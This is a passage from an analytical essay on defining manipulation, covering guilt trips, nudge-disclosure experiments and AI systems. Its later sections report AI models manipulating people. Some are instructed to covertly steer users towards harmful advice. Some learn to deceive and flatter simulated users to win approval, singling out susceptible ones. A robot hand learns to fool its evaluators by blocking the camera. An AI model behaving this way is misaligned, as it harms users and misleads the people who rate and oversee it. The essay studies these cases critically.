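| The friend | Not on this ground. The friend only asks. | No, unless the friend has picked someone who can't refuse |

The nagging teenager is the strongest case for the pressure account, because on that account nagging can be manipulation even when it involves no secret or mistake. If such cases really are manipulation, they also refute the view that manipulation must be hidden, but defenders of that view can dispute that they are.

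Rudinow's definition covers more of the cases, but it relies heavily on the word "weakness" to do so. Everyone would be susceptible to an effective subliminal image, just as everyone is afraid of a gun. If a susceptibility that everyone shares can be a weakness, the robber seems to exploit one too. Rudinow could answer that giving in to a gun is usually sensible, whereas nobody has a good reason to buy a drink because of an image she didn't see. But then "weakness" means a way of failing to respond to reasons, and his definition comes very close to Renzo's.

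## Whether manipulation must be hidden

Under Leturc and Bonnet's definition, an agent can't manipulate a target who knows that the agent is deliberately getting her to act. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum agree that manipulation must be hidden, but because they define it as hidden influence, they are also committed to the claim that all hidden influence is manipulation. A clear case of open manipulation would show that manipulation needn't be hidden, but refuting the second claim would take a clear case of hidden influence that isn't manipulative.

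### Guilt trips, nagging and other open tactics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the covert-influence view works well for misdirection, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment), and influences that exploit fast, automatic thinking, which people can't observe in themselves. But it objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are rather hard not to notice. The same is true of emotional blackmail, such as threatening to end a friendship.

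Some of these tactics depend on the target noticing them. Suppose a woman threatens never to speak to her brother again if he invites their father to his wedding, and he leaves their father off the list. Her threat would be useless if he didn't know what she wanted. Similarly, a parent can't buy what the teenager is nagging for without knowing what it is. So the manipulators in these cases weren't just careless about hiding something.

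Belohrad would answer that the manipulator hides her real intentions. This might matter because someone who knows that you are trying to influence her, but is wrong about why, may see no reason to resist. The sister might say she is hurt when she really wants to punish their father. But she might also mean exactly what she says, and her threat would still be emotional blackmail. A defender of this view can always imagine a further aim that the brother hasn't noticed, but this shows only that some blackmailers have one.

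Whitfield sets a weaker condition, that the manipulator's methods make her intentions deniable. This fits many guilt trips well. A mother tells her son, "Don't worry about me, I'm used to spending Christmas alone." If he accuses her of trying to make him feel guilty, she can reply that she was telling him not to worry. But suppose she admits it, and he feels guilty and comes home anyway. It would be odd if her honesty meant that she hadn't manipulated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger can plausibly deny the intention. Deniability is also weaker than concealment, since the son knows what his mother is doing even when she can deny it.

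Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that some targets of nagging don't realise how it is affecting them, and couldn't easily find out. A worn-out parent may decide that a phone would be useful in an emergency, without realising that he would have rejected this argument a week ago. He knows the teenager has been nagging him, but thinks the argument changed his mind. Eric Cave describes a related possibility, which he calls motive manipulation, in which the influence engages a motive the target isn't conscious of. The son who comes home for Christmas might not realise how afraid he is of losing his mother's approval.

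But another parent whose teenager behaves in the same way may notice the influence and know that he is giving in because he is exhausted. Cave himself doesn't claim that all manipulation uses unconscious motives.

A defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden could still reply that these tactics are mild coercion, not manipulation. The sister does threaten her brother, and a nagging teenager in effect threatens to go on nagging. "Coercion" may be too strong a word if the target has a reasonable alternative to giving in, but the defender could call the tactics pressure instead. This departs from ordinary usage, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a well-supported theory might lead us to revise some of our judgments about particular tactics. One reason to revise them here is that the parent can tell the teenager to stop, whereas someone who hasn't noticed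 an influence can't object or agree to it. If that difference matters enough, it makes sense to use separate words for hidden and open influence.

This reply works less well for guilt trips. The father in Barnhill's example, who makes his daughter feel guilty about her trip to Brazil, doesn't threaten to do anything if she goes. Recognizing what he is doing may not help her, because people often still feel guilty after deciding they did nothing wrong. His influence is neither hidden nor a threat, but it is natural to call it manipulation.

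| Tactic | Is the aim hidden? | Can the influencer deny it? | Might the target miss how it works? | Is there a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | No | Rarely | Yes, if exhaustion feels like a change of mind | In effect, of more nagging |
| Emotional blackmail | Not necessarily, since the target has to know what to do | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Peer pressure | Usually not | Yes, if nobody says anything openly | Often | Often, of disapproval |
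| Guilt trip | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Not necessarily |

A defender of the concealment account could use different replies for different rows, leaving only the cases in which a target sees through a guilt trip and gives in anyway. Someone who finds the rest of the account convincing might accept the odd verdict that these aren't manipulation. But the cases are ordinary, and many people have probably experienced one in their own family.

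### Tact and background music

Suppose a host knows that one of her guests has just lost his job. Whenever the conversation drifts towards work, she asks somebody about their holidays to keep him off the subject. She makes sure he doesn't notice, because that would embarrass him. He has a pleasant evening and never mentions his job. Most people would call this tact rather than manipulation, even though the influence is hidden and also seems to meet Leturc and Bonnet's longer definition.

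The host isn't a counterexample under Cohen's broad, morally neutral usage. But in ordinary speech, telling her that she manipulated her guest would be an unfair accusation.

The café owner chooses slow music to keep her customers longer. It is hard to say whether they could easily become aware of her influence, since the music is obvious but its effect isn't. She may well be manipulating them under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Leturc and Bonnet require the manipulator to make sure of the target's ignorance, which excludes her if she is open about the music but doesn't exclude the tactful host.

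The café owner can't defend her choice of music merely by saying that a café has to sound like something and that even silence would have influenced people. People often use this argument to defend nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or changing prices much. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is going to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. The example doesn't show that the owner manipulates anyone, though, because the man's act would have been wrong even if his rival had seen him coming.

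### Telling people about a default

Some claims about hidden influence can be tested. Strudler's condition is that the influence works only because the target is unaware of it. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly suggested that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling people about a nudge should weaken it.

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with defaults, options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to decide. The paper reports 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. Participants were about 50 years old on average and better educated than Americans as a whole.

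The form asked about five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. The answers already ticked favoured prolonging life for a random half of the participants and favoured comfort, which meant declining the treatment, for the others. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and the rest only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

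| When participants learned of the default | Chose comfort, with comfort ticked | Chose comfort, with prolonging life ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first form | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before the first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |

These are averages over the five treatments. The warning seems to have removed much of the effect but not all of it. Among people warned in advance, the remaining effect was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for any of the other four treatments. On the second form, participants who had only just learned about the default still differed by 11 points, depending on which answers had been ticked on the first form. Neither the default nor the warning affected answers to a more general question about the goals of care, perhaps because people already had firm views about it.

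Loewenstein and colleagues also told participants that other people had received the opposite default. This was a good precaution, because nobody could then reasonably treat the ticked answers as medical advice. In the warning, they explained what a default is and which answers might be ticked, but not that ticked answers tend to sway people. Participants therefore knew about the default but may not have known that it could influence them.

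A later experiment, by Bruns and colleagues (2018), did tell people this. It is one of the studies pooled in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters gave 498 students in Germany and the Netherlands 10 euros each, some of which they could donate to buy and retire carbon emission permits. Most students saw a default button that would donate 8 euros, though they could enter another amount. Some of these students also read that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher donations, or both.

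| What students saw | Number of students | Average donation (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | 1.82 |
| Default only | 171 | 2.95 |
| Default and a warning that it might influence them | 162 | 3.04 |
| Default and its purpose | 39 | 2.92 |
| Default, warning and purpose | 41 | 2.85 |

The default raised donations by about a euro, and the messages made no significant difference. The comparison is reasonably informative for the warning alone. The groups that learned the purpose were much smaller, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a margin of error about as large as the default's effect. The experiment could therefore have missed a substantial effect of learning the purpose.

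Bruns and colleagues reviewed 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people who received a message about a nudge were somewhat more likely to do what it encouraged than people who received the same nudge without the message. But the difference disappeared when they looked only at the few studies that included a group with no nudge. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results, a few research teams produced much of the evidence, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) also challenges the usual conclusion that transparency does not change the effects of nudges.

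A message about a nudge can itself influence people. Telling students that a default is there to encourage climate donations also reminds them that climate donations are a good thing. Who provides the message, and why, may matter too. *Transparent by choice*, which covers two studies of online defaults with 364 participants, found that people distinguished between companies that disclose a default voluntarily and companies that do so because the law requires it. Volunteering the information may make a company seem more trustworthy. So if a disclosed default works as well as an undisclosed one, it may work for different reasons.

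### When disclosure does weaken an influence

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a very different result from an experiment in which 488 American adults asked a language model for advice, for example about managing money. The researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments, and to hide that it was doing so. After the model's third reply, about half of the participants began to see notices that named its tactics, explained how they worked and revealed their aim.

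Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without the notices moved 15.3 points towards the view the model was pushing, and those with the notices moved 3.3 points. It isn't clear how much of the 3.3-point shift came from the model's influence after the disclosure. Some of it may have happened during the first three replies. Some may also have happened without the model's influence, because participants discussed topics on which their first ratings had been low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again.

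The chatbot's influence thus seems to have depended heavily on concealment, whereas the influence of a default often doesn't. This may be because the notices revealed much more than a sentence about a default does, and because the aim they revealed was bad for the user. A student who learns that a default is meant to help the climate may be happy to go along with it, but someone who learns that her financial adviser wants her to take dangerous risks has a good reason to change her mind.

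These experiments show how particular influences work, but they can't settle what "manipulation" means. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their findings could ease concerns that nudges are manipulative or involve trickery. That follows if manipulation has to work *by means of* concealment, as in Strudler's condition, but not on Leturc and Bonnet's definition, because someone can deliberately hide a default that would have worked just as well in the open. If manipulation interferes with people's response to their reasons, a default that still sways them after a warning might be more worrying, because knowing about it didn't help.

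The chatbot experiment doesn't show that hiddenness is necessary either. The study defines manipulation by an AI system as covert steering towards a hidden objective, yet still calls the agent manipulative after the notices have revealed what it is doing. This is consistent if "manipulative" means that the agent is still trying to manipulate people. But someone who rejects the concealment account would say that it was still manipulating the participants who followed it despite the notices, and the belief ratings fit either description.

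### What ordinary people think

If the question is partly about what "manipulation" means, it would help to know when people use the word. The studies of undue influence and emotional AI mentioned earlier concern related ideas. Bruns and colleagues cite surveys in which most Europeans and Americans approve of nudges, and support open nudges more than covert ones. But these surveys measure approval, and a person could support a covert health campaign while still calling it manipulative.

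The experiment on climate donations provides more relevant evidence. After the 413 students who were given a default had made their decisions, they rated whether it was manipulative, put pressure on them, or threatened their freedom or autonomy. Students who had read that the default might influence them gave much the same ratings as those who hadn't. However, the questionnaire drew everyone's attention to the default, so the students without a warning had also had a chance to think about its influence by the time they judged it. The similar ratings therefore don't establish that awareness makes no difference to what people call manipulative.

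In the chatbot experiment, people who saw the notices were much less likely to trust that the model had good intentions, with an average rating of 3.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.02 for the others. They also thought it less ethical and less reliable. They learned about its harmful aim and its tactics at the same time, so we can't tell from the ratings how much they minded the concealment itself. The notices also used the word "manipulative", so we don't know whether participants would have chosen it themselves.

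*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that an earlier version of its model, tried out in 12 interviews before the main experiment, was often so obvious that participants recognised its manipulative intent without help. The researchers later made it subtler. This is weak evidence that people still think of an influence as manipulative once they notice it, and it relies on the researchers' own description. A more direct test would be to give people the same story about a guilt trip, vary only whether the target sees through it, and ask whether she was manipulated.

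### Finding out what a target knows

To apply the concealment account to real cases, we have to find out what the target was aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. If we measure this by asking her, her answer may be wrong. She may sincerely say that a recommendation had no effect on her when it did, or blame an algorithm for a choice she would have made anyway.

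Asking people whether they noticed an influence can also produce the awareness it is supposed to measure. People tend to agree with what a questioner suggests, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. If a researcher asks, "Did you notice that the app was trying to make you stay longer?", some users will say yes although it had never occurred to them. Researchers can partly correct for this by asking the same question of people who used a version of the app that wasn't trying to make them stay longer. If 30% of them also say yes, then 35% among the other users is poor evidence that many people noticed anything.

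An open question is less suggestive. Before revealing the assistant's aim, the chatbot researchers asked participants what they thought it had been trying to achieve. But a vague answer is hard to score. In the early interviews for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one person sensed that the chatbot was pressuring them but couldn't tell how. Whether that influence was hidden depends on which account of concealment one accepts, so a single yes-or-no question about awareness can't test for concealment under every account.

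Researchers could instead test how well people understand a system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that covert action is less likely when people understand how a system operates. But such a test measures covertness only indirectly. A person may be unable to predict a shopping site's next recommendation and still know that the site is designed to get her to spend more. An engineer who understands the software in detail may also fail to notice its effect on her own shopping.

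Watching how people behave isn't a reliable substitute either, because someone may notice an influence without objecting to it. Participants who had seen notices about the chatbot's manipulation challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and didn't push back at all in about 40%.

Outside observers may not identify the tactics much better. When two of the researchers independently labelled the tactics in 100 of the chatbot's replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The notices in the experiment were usable because the researchers took the labels from the chatbot's plans, which an ordinary user of a commercial system could not see.

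## Whether manipulation must be deliberate

The chatbot that gave people harmful advice was following its researchers' instructions. Many influences are unplanned. A man sulks without thinking about it and his wife gives in, or a video site ends up, through trial and error, showing people videos that anger them because angry people watch for longer. Whether either can be manipulation depends on how much a manipulator has to intend.

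### Plans, recklessness and indifference

The best argument for requiring intent is that without it, accidents would count as manipulation. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines that Iago had been honest and that Othello came to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream. Othello's belief would be just as false, but nobody would have manipulated him. Other people can cause such accidents too. Suppose a colleague chats about redundancies at lunch, and you get scared and withdraw your offer on a house. He manipulated you if he raised the subject because he wanted the house himself, but not if he knew nothing about your offer, even though his words and your fear would be the same in both cases.

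This argument shows that manipulation needs an aim, but not what the aim has to be. Leturc and Bonnet require a manipulator to both use the target and hide this deliberately. Noggle and Renzo require an attempt to make the target go wrong in some way. In a 2014 chapter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". She adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intention.

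For example, a mother who wants her son to visit on Sunday might say whatever comes into her head: that her chest has been hurting, that his brother would have come, that he'll be sorry when she's gone. She isn't trying to make him reason badly, and would be just as pleased if a good reason persuaded him. But on Baron's account, she can still count as a manipulator because she doesn't stop to ask whether what she says is true or fair.

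In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. If Baron uses the word in that sense, the mother must have some idea that she may be frightening her son unfairly. A mother who had never considered this would be negligent instead, and it isn't obvious that negligence is enough for manipulation.

Klenk's account doesn't require the manipulator to have noticed any risk. He thinks a manipulator aims to affect another person in some way but doesn't choose a method for its ability to reveal reasons. A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to recognise and act on the reasons she has. A picture or a show of emotion can do this, just as an argument can. Klenk originally described manipulators as careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he calls them indifferent, because "careless" suggested lazy people, and someone like Iago plans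 with great care.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk sets two conditions for avoiding manipulation: the method has to reveal reasons, and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. A teacher who draws a diagram to explain a proof but only confuses her class therefore counts as a manipulator, because her method revealed no reasons, even though she cared only about explaining the proof. The 2024 wording avoids this result because it requires only that the purpose of revealing reasons explain her choice of method.

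Klenk also argues that the fraudster is a problem for accounts that require an intention to deceive, because a fraudster cares about getting the money and not about the false belief. This isn't convincing, because the fraudster still intends the false belief as a means of getting the money, just as a burglar who doesn't care about broken windows intends to break one to get in. Klenk's account is more plausibly needed where nobody has a plan at all.

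### Sulking out of habit

Suppose Ned sulks whenever his wife, Nina, makes a plan he doesn't like. He learned to do it as a child, when it usually worked, and he would be surprised to hear that he does it to get his way. Tonight she wants to visit her sister. He goes quiet, she gives up the visit, and he cheers up.

On Noggle's 1996 account, Ned isn't acting manipulatively, because he has no view about how sorry for him Nina should feel and so isn't trying to make her feel sorrier than he thinks she should. Leturc and Bonnet's definition also excludes him, because nobody can manipulate unwittingly in KBE.

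On Baron's account, the answer depends on whether a habit can include an aim. Ned's sulking is more clearly manipulation on Klenk's account. Klenk describes people who sulk, charm and pressure others because they are consumed by a need, conscious or not, to get what they want. Ned's sulking may show Nina that he is unhappy, but he doesn't sulk to help her decide well.

Both accounts still have to exclude a man who is simply disappointed, and whose wife sees it in his face and changes her plans out of kindness. He and Ned should differ in when they sulk. Getting his way probably explains Ned's sulking if he sulks only when Nina is there to see it, stops as soon as she gives in, and never sulks with people who ignore it, but probably not if he mopes just as much when he's alone.

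| Account | Sulks as a plan | Sulks out of habit because it works | Is just disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leturc and Bonnet | Only if he makes sure she doesn't know | No | No |
| Noggle (1996) | Yes, if he thinks she will feel sorrier for him than she should | No | No |
| Baron | Yes | Yes, if the habit contains an aim and he is reckless about how he pursues it | No |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | No |

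In a similar example from Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan is manipulative. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that children sometimes seem manipulative before they are old enough to form complicated intentions, and that it would be odd if a theory made it impossible for them to be manipulative.

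A definition that allows unwitting manipulation makes false accusations easier. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes manipulation as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with people, but suggests that it can also be a normal response to being locked up. A nurse who sees a patient cry whenever visiting hours end might infer that the crying has an aim, when the patient is only sad that the visitors have left. The pattern is evidence of an aim only if an aim explains it better than sadness does.

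### Four axes for artificial agents

The same problem arises for software, which can influence people consistently without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, describes four "axes" that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use.

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person increase the reward the system receives in training? |
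| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how to do this? |
| Covertness | How unaware is the person of what the system is doing? |
| Harm | Does the influence make the person worse off? |

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts to show someone. Each time it does this, it receives a reward, such as the number of minutes she spends on the site. What it shows her today may change her mood or tastes, which affect how long she stays tomorrow. A system that maximises the total reward over time therefore has an incentive to change her mood or tastes.

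Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman visits a site twice, and on each visit the system can show her gardening posts or posts that anger her. When she is calm, she stays 10 minutes for gardening posts and 6 for posts that anger her. But if she sees posts that anger her on the first visit, she is hooked on the argument by the second, and then stays only 4 minutes for gardening posts and 20 for posts that anger her.

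| First visit | Second visit | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Gardening | Angry | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Angry | Gardening | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Angry | Angry | 6 + 20 = 26 |

A system that maximises a user's time on each visit separately shows her gardening posts on both visits. A system that maximises her total time across the two visits shows her angry posts, even if nobody has instructed it to make her angry, because it loses 4 minutes on the first visit but gains 10 on the second.

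Carroll and colleagues mention that several platforms seem to be considering systems that optimise long-term measures, and that one original motive was to reduce clickbait. In this example, optimising over a longer period gives the system an incentive to change its user. But systems that optimise short-term measures aren't necessarily safe. If a company repeatedly retrains and adjusts its recommender and keeps whichever version earns most, it may end up with one that changes users in profitable ways.

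One remedy is to have the system choose posts as if they had no effect on the user. It would then predict that the woman will stay calm and that showing angry posts twice will yield 12 minutes, so it would choose gardening. This removes its incentive to make her angry, but not its incentive to exploit anger she already feels. If an argument elsewhere had already made her angry, the system would still show her angry posts, because it would predict 20 minutes from them instead of 4.

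An incentive to manipulate isn't enough to make a system manipulate, because the system may have too little data or training to learn that manipulation would increase its reward. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because a language model can imitate manipulative passages from the novels it was trained on even if doing so doesn't increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore look at the whole training setup, not just the objective.

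Carroll and colleagues consider intent because systems often try things at random to learn. If a recommender shows a user one angry post while experimenting, the influence may be covert, harmful and profitable, but it still seems accidental. Requiring a systematic pattern excludes this case. They stress that we can describe a system's intent without taking a position on whether it has a mind, and that doing so doesn't excuse its designers.

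It would be too broad to instead define manipulation as any influence that a system has an incentive to exert. A program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' results has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. A person may also ask a system to influence her, for example to get her interested in mathematics.

### Replacing intent with benefit

*Alignment of Language Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, defines manipulation without requiring intent. Under their definition, a language system's communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: the communication bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or the system pressured her by penalizing refusal.

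They take a similar approach to deception, adapting a definition that biologists use for animal signals. A hoverfly has yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, so birds leave it alone. This response benefits the fly and would be appropriate if the fly could sting, but it can't. The stripes are deceptive in this sense, although the fly doesn't intend anything.

Kenton and colleagues use benefit to the AI system as a condition for manipulation instead of intent, because it is difficult to establish what a system intends, if it intends anything. Benefit is easier to measure, since engineers usually know what a system's training rewards, and they can also change it. The benefit condition is supposed to separate manipulation from mere error, because an error that brings the system no benefit doesn't count as manipulation.

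But an error can benefit the system by accident. Suppose a chatbot adds up someone's savings and gives too high a total. She is delighted and clicks the thumbs-up button, which the developers use as a reward. Her false belief has led her to respond in a way that benefits the system, so the definition counts a mistake in arithmetic as manipulation. To exclude it, we would have to add that the system gives such answers *because* people reward them.

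In Klenk's account, a function can take the place of an intention in explaining why an influence takes the form it does. Some websites make it easy to start a subscription and very hard to cancel it. The function of locking customers in explains this design, even if no particular designer had that purpose. Similarly, the function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, and it selects videos for that effect, not because they reveal reasons to watch them. Klenk therefore thinks that the system's influence can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be.

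This account has the advantage of covering the recommender and the man who sulks out of habit in the same way, but it may cover far too much. The program that chooses maths exercises selects whatever raises test scores, so, like YouTube, it does not select content for revealing reasons. A better understanding of mathematics may count as a better grasp of reasons, but the program would choose rote drills if they raised scores faster. Klenk recognises that the account might classify too many AI systems as manipulative.

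The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another option, that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This puts the responsibility on someone who can do something about it. But two companies might release identical recommenders after very different amounts of testing, and it would be strange if only the less careful company's system manipulated its users.

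Klenk also separates whether a system manipulates from whether a person has been manipulated. Othello would be in the same position if Iago were a robot. On this view, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". The definition depends heavily on that qualifier. If an employer illegally withholds a worker's wages and she takes an evening job to pay the rent, an injustice explains her decision, but nobody would say she had been manipulated into it.

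### A test of intent with numbers

Some computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it. Carroll and colleagues summarise a basic definition by Ashton, who drew on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result of its action if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that the action will cause it, and benefits from the result.

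The recommender that maximises total minutes can meet all four conditions when it gets the woman hooked. It could have shown her gardening posts instead, and it can tell from her behaviour whether she is hooked. If it has a model of how users change, it predicts that angry posts will hook her. It also gains 6 minutes overall.

But Ashton's definition also covers welcome side effects. Suppose the woman spends 2 of the 6 minutes on the first visit writing angry comments. The system foresees the comments and benefits from them, so by this definition it intends them. Yet it would have shown her the same posts even without the comments.

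Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner have a way to separate the two. In outline, their test imagines that the agent will get a result whatever it does, and asks whether some other action would then be at least as good. If so, the agent acted as it did in order to get that result. (A further condition leaves out anything that isn't needed to make the other action as good.)

| What the system gets whatever it does | Best total if it starts with gardening | Total if it shows angry posts twice |
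|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 20 = 26 |
| The 2 minutes of comments | 20 + 2 = 22 | 26 |
| A hooked user on the second visit | 10 + 20 = 30 | 26 |

The system showed the woman angry posts on the first visit in order to get her hooked, because it would do better to start with gardening posts if she were going to be hooked by the second visit anyway. It didn't choose the angry posts to get the comments, because they would still be the better choice if she were going to write the comments anyway.

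This calculation requires knowing what the system values and what it predicts. Carroll and colleagues note that many systems, including language models, have no explicit model of the world to inspect. Later work by Kenton and others offers a more practical approach, defining agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Engineers could retrain the recommender on simulated users who don't get hooked by angry posts. Showing angry posts twice would then yield 12 minutes and gardening posts would yield 20, so a system that had been showing angry posts for their effect on the user should switch to gardening posts.

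Ned would pass a similar test if he gave up sulking once Nina had ignored it for long enough. But this wouldn't show that he had planned the sulking, since habits also fade when they stop getting results. A recommender that has learned only by trial and error could likewise pass without planning. The test can show that an effect on people explains a behaviour, but not that the system worked out the effect in advance.

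### Training on people's approval

Developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Kenton and colleagues worried in 2021 that this could lead to feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates people into rating it more highly. For example, people may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one even when the confident answer is wrong.

Early experiments showed that systems could learn to look successful without doing the task. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to block the camera's view of the ball, which made it look as if it had succeeded. Kenton and colleagues mention a program trained to write summaries that eventually scored highly on a model of human preferences while people rated its summaries poorly. Only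 the hand's behaviour comes close to manipulation, because it misled the people judging it, whereas the summariser exploited errors in a model of their preferences.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to get approval through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

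The models treated the 2% differently, which makes accident a poor explanation. They used these tactics mostly where the tactics earned approval, as we would expect if approval explained the behavior. This pattern is weaker evidence of planning, because training can teach a model to respond to signs of susceptibility with one kind of answer without the model predicting how the user will react. The users were also simulated, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but not how often real people experience it.

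In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed, but it does show that a company can release a model that flatters people without having set out to make one.

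Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that the models manipulated anyone. If manipulation requires a conscious plan, the experiments don't come close to establishing one. If it requires only that the behaviour occurs because it gets a response, and that the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons, the simulated therapist is a clear case. More experiments could show whether a model predicts its users' reactions, which matters to a test like Ashton's, but not whether manipulation requires such prediction.

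Whether a definition should require intent can reasonably depend on what the definition is for. When we blame a person, it matters a great deal whether she knew what she was doing, and a definition that ignored this would treat Ned the same as Iago. An engineer deciding whether to release a chatbot mainly needs to know whether it will keep doing the same thing to other people. For that purpose, behavior that would stop if it no longer earned approval is worth fixing whether or not the chatbot planned it.

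### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

European Union lawmakers faced this choice when they wrote Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. Franklin and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if they have "the objective to or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system does this by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The system must also cause that person to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

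The final Act, passed in 2024, also covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended to cause significant harm either. But the word "purposefully" still applies to the techniques, or at least to the manipulative ones, and it is less clear whose purpose counts. If only people's purposes count, a recommender that learned by itself to make users angry might fall outside the ban, unless its techniques were subliminal or deceptive.

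Franklin and colleagues propose judging a system's purpose by how it behaves, using Ashton's four conditions. By that test, the recommender that gets its user hooked would be using a purposefully manipulative technique. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques without any human intending it, for instance from training data or human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

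Franklin and colleagues also object that the draft protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might change what someone likes now and affect what she does only much later. In the example, the angry posts keep the woman on the site for less time on her first visit than gardening posts would have. An inspector who looked only at that visit would conclude that the system was bad at holding her attention, and would miss the change in her preferences that made the second visit twice as long.

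## Where manipulation meets persuasion, deception and coercion

To measure how often a system manipulates people, an inspector has to decide which of its arguments, lies and threats count as manipulation. Researchers define manipulation differently, so a message that is manipulation under one definition can be persuasion under another.

### How the borders differ

In KBE, persuasion is getting someone to believe something, manipulation is secretly getting her to do something, and deception is supposed to be persuasion that also hides something. Manipulation needn't involve persuasion, as the subliminal advertisement shows.

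*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion, coercion and exploitation as separate forms of influence. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and counts deception as the kind of manipulation that produces false beliefs. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of violence, whereas people can at least in theory resist persuasion. Exploitation is unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances. But the paper's example of exploitation, an AI system that uses people's poor command of a language to manipulate them, seems to be manipulation as well.

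They also say that coercion is overt and manipulation covert, yet their working definition of manipulative AI output doesn't mention covertness. The output must be likely to influence someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, it must exploit mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, and it must be likely to damage that person's decision-making. They accept that manipulation can work by triggering emotions the target is conscious of, so an open guilt trip could qualify. They admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may give a client sound evidence that exercise is healthy and shame him about his body in the same conversation.

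*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* adopts this scheme. It excludes coercion from manipulation because coercion forcibly restricts the target's options, and it excludes nudging because nudging changes how the options are arranged. A cafeteria manager who moves the salad to eye level would therefore not be manipulating anyone.

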